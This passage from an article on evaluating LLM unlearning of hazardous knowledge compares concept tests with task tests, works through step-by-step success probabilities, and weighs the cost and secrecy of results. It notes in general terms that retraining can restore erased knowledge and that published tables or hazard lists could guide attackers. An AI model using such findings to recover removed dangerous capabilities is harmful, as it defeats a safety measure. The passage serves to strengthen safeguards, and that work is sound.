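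Evaluators can test the harmful task itself, or a safe substitute, because such a test doesn't depend on how the model reaches the answer. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) gives models biological design tools and scores their designs against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody has to make the designs. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends tasks that match the separate steps of a path to harm, which would let evaluators estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path.

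Suppose a task has five independent steps and a model succeeds at each with probability 0.8. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If unlearning reduces the probability of success at one step to 0.1, the chance falls to 4%. But a person who can get that step from a book or an expert needs the model only for the other four, which it has a 41% chance of completing. A task test should therefore report success at each step as well as on the whole task, and should include the tools and search engines a real user would have.

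Task tests can also miss remaining knowledge. Evaluators can try only some of the possible tasks, and a model may fail one because it uses its tools poorly, not because it lacks the knowledge. Better tools could then restore the ability without any change to the model. Developers need both concept tests and task tests because they detect different failures.

The other reply is to make a narrower claim, which can be true even if no list of tasks is ever complete. Yoon, Jun and No want researchers who make claims about unlearning to specify the guarantee and the model used for comparison. A defensible claim might be: "On each of these 40 concepts, in four languages and five question forms, the model scored within five points of a model that never learned them, before and after 1,000 steps of retraining." The evaluator would also list the tasks tested and state that other combinations of knowledge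 remain untested.

### Cost and secrecy

At 230 questions per concept, a list of 40 concepts needs 9,200 questions, about two and a half times as many as WMDP contains. Experts have to write or check them, which probably costs more than running them. Testing each concept after retraining, with three random seeds and a control, takes 240 retraining runs, though these can be short, as Che and colleagues' were. The control may cost more than everything else together, and *ConceptGuard* limited its control to two of its four models to save computing power.

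Evaluators can save money by running the cheap tests first. Erasure is incomplete if even one hazardous concept clearly survives, so when a model still answers direct questions about one correctly, evaluators don't need a control or 240 retraining runs.

The results are sensitive because they show which dangerous subjects remain in the model. In the invented example, an attacker could learn from a published table to ask about concept 10 and to retrain the model for concept 9. The hazard list could also help an attacker, since it sets out what a harmful task requires. Hu, Kale and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark might make it easier to break weakly unlearned models. *ConceptGuard* comes with a notice that restricts it to research, but the notice can't prevent other uses.

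A developer could publish the method, the number of concepts tested and the spread of scores, but name the surviving concepts only to people who can fix the problem or check the work, such as a government testing institute. Keeping the test questions private also prevents developers who haven't seen them from building methods to fit them. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) warns that vague targets let developers do this with published questions.

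Secrecy protects less when the weights are public, because an attacker can run similar tests and make their own map. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the list for missing concepts, which this procedure would never test.
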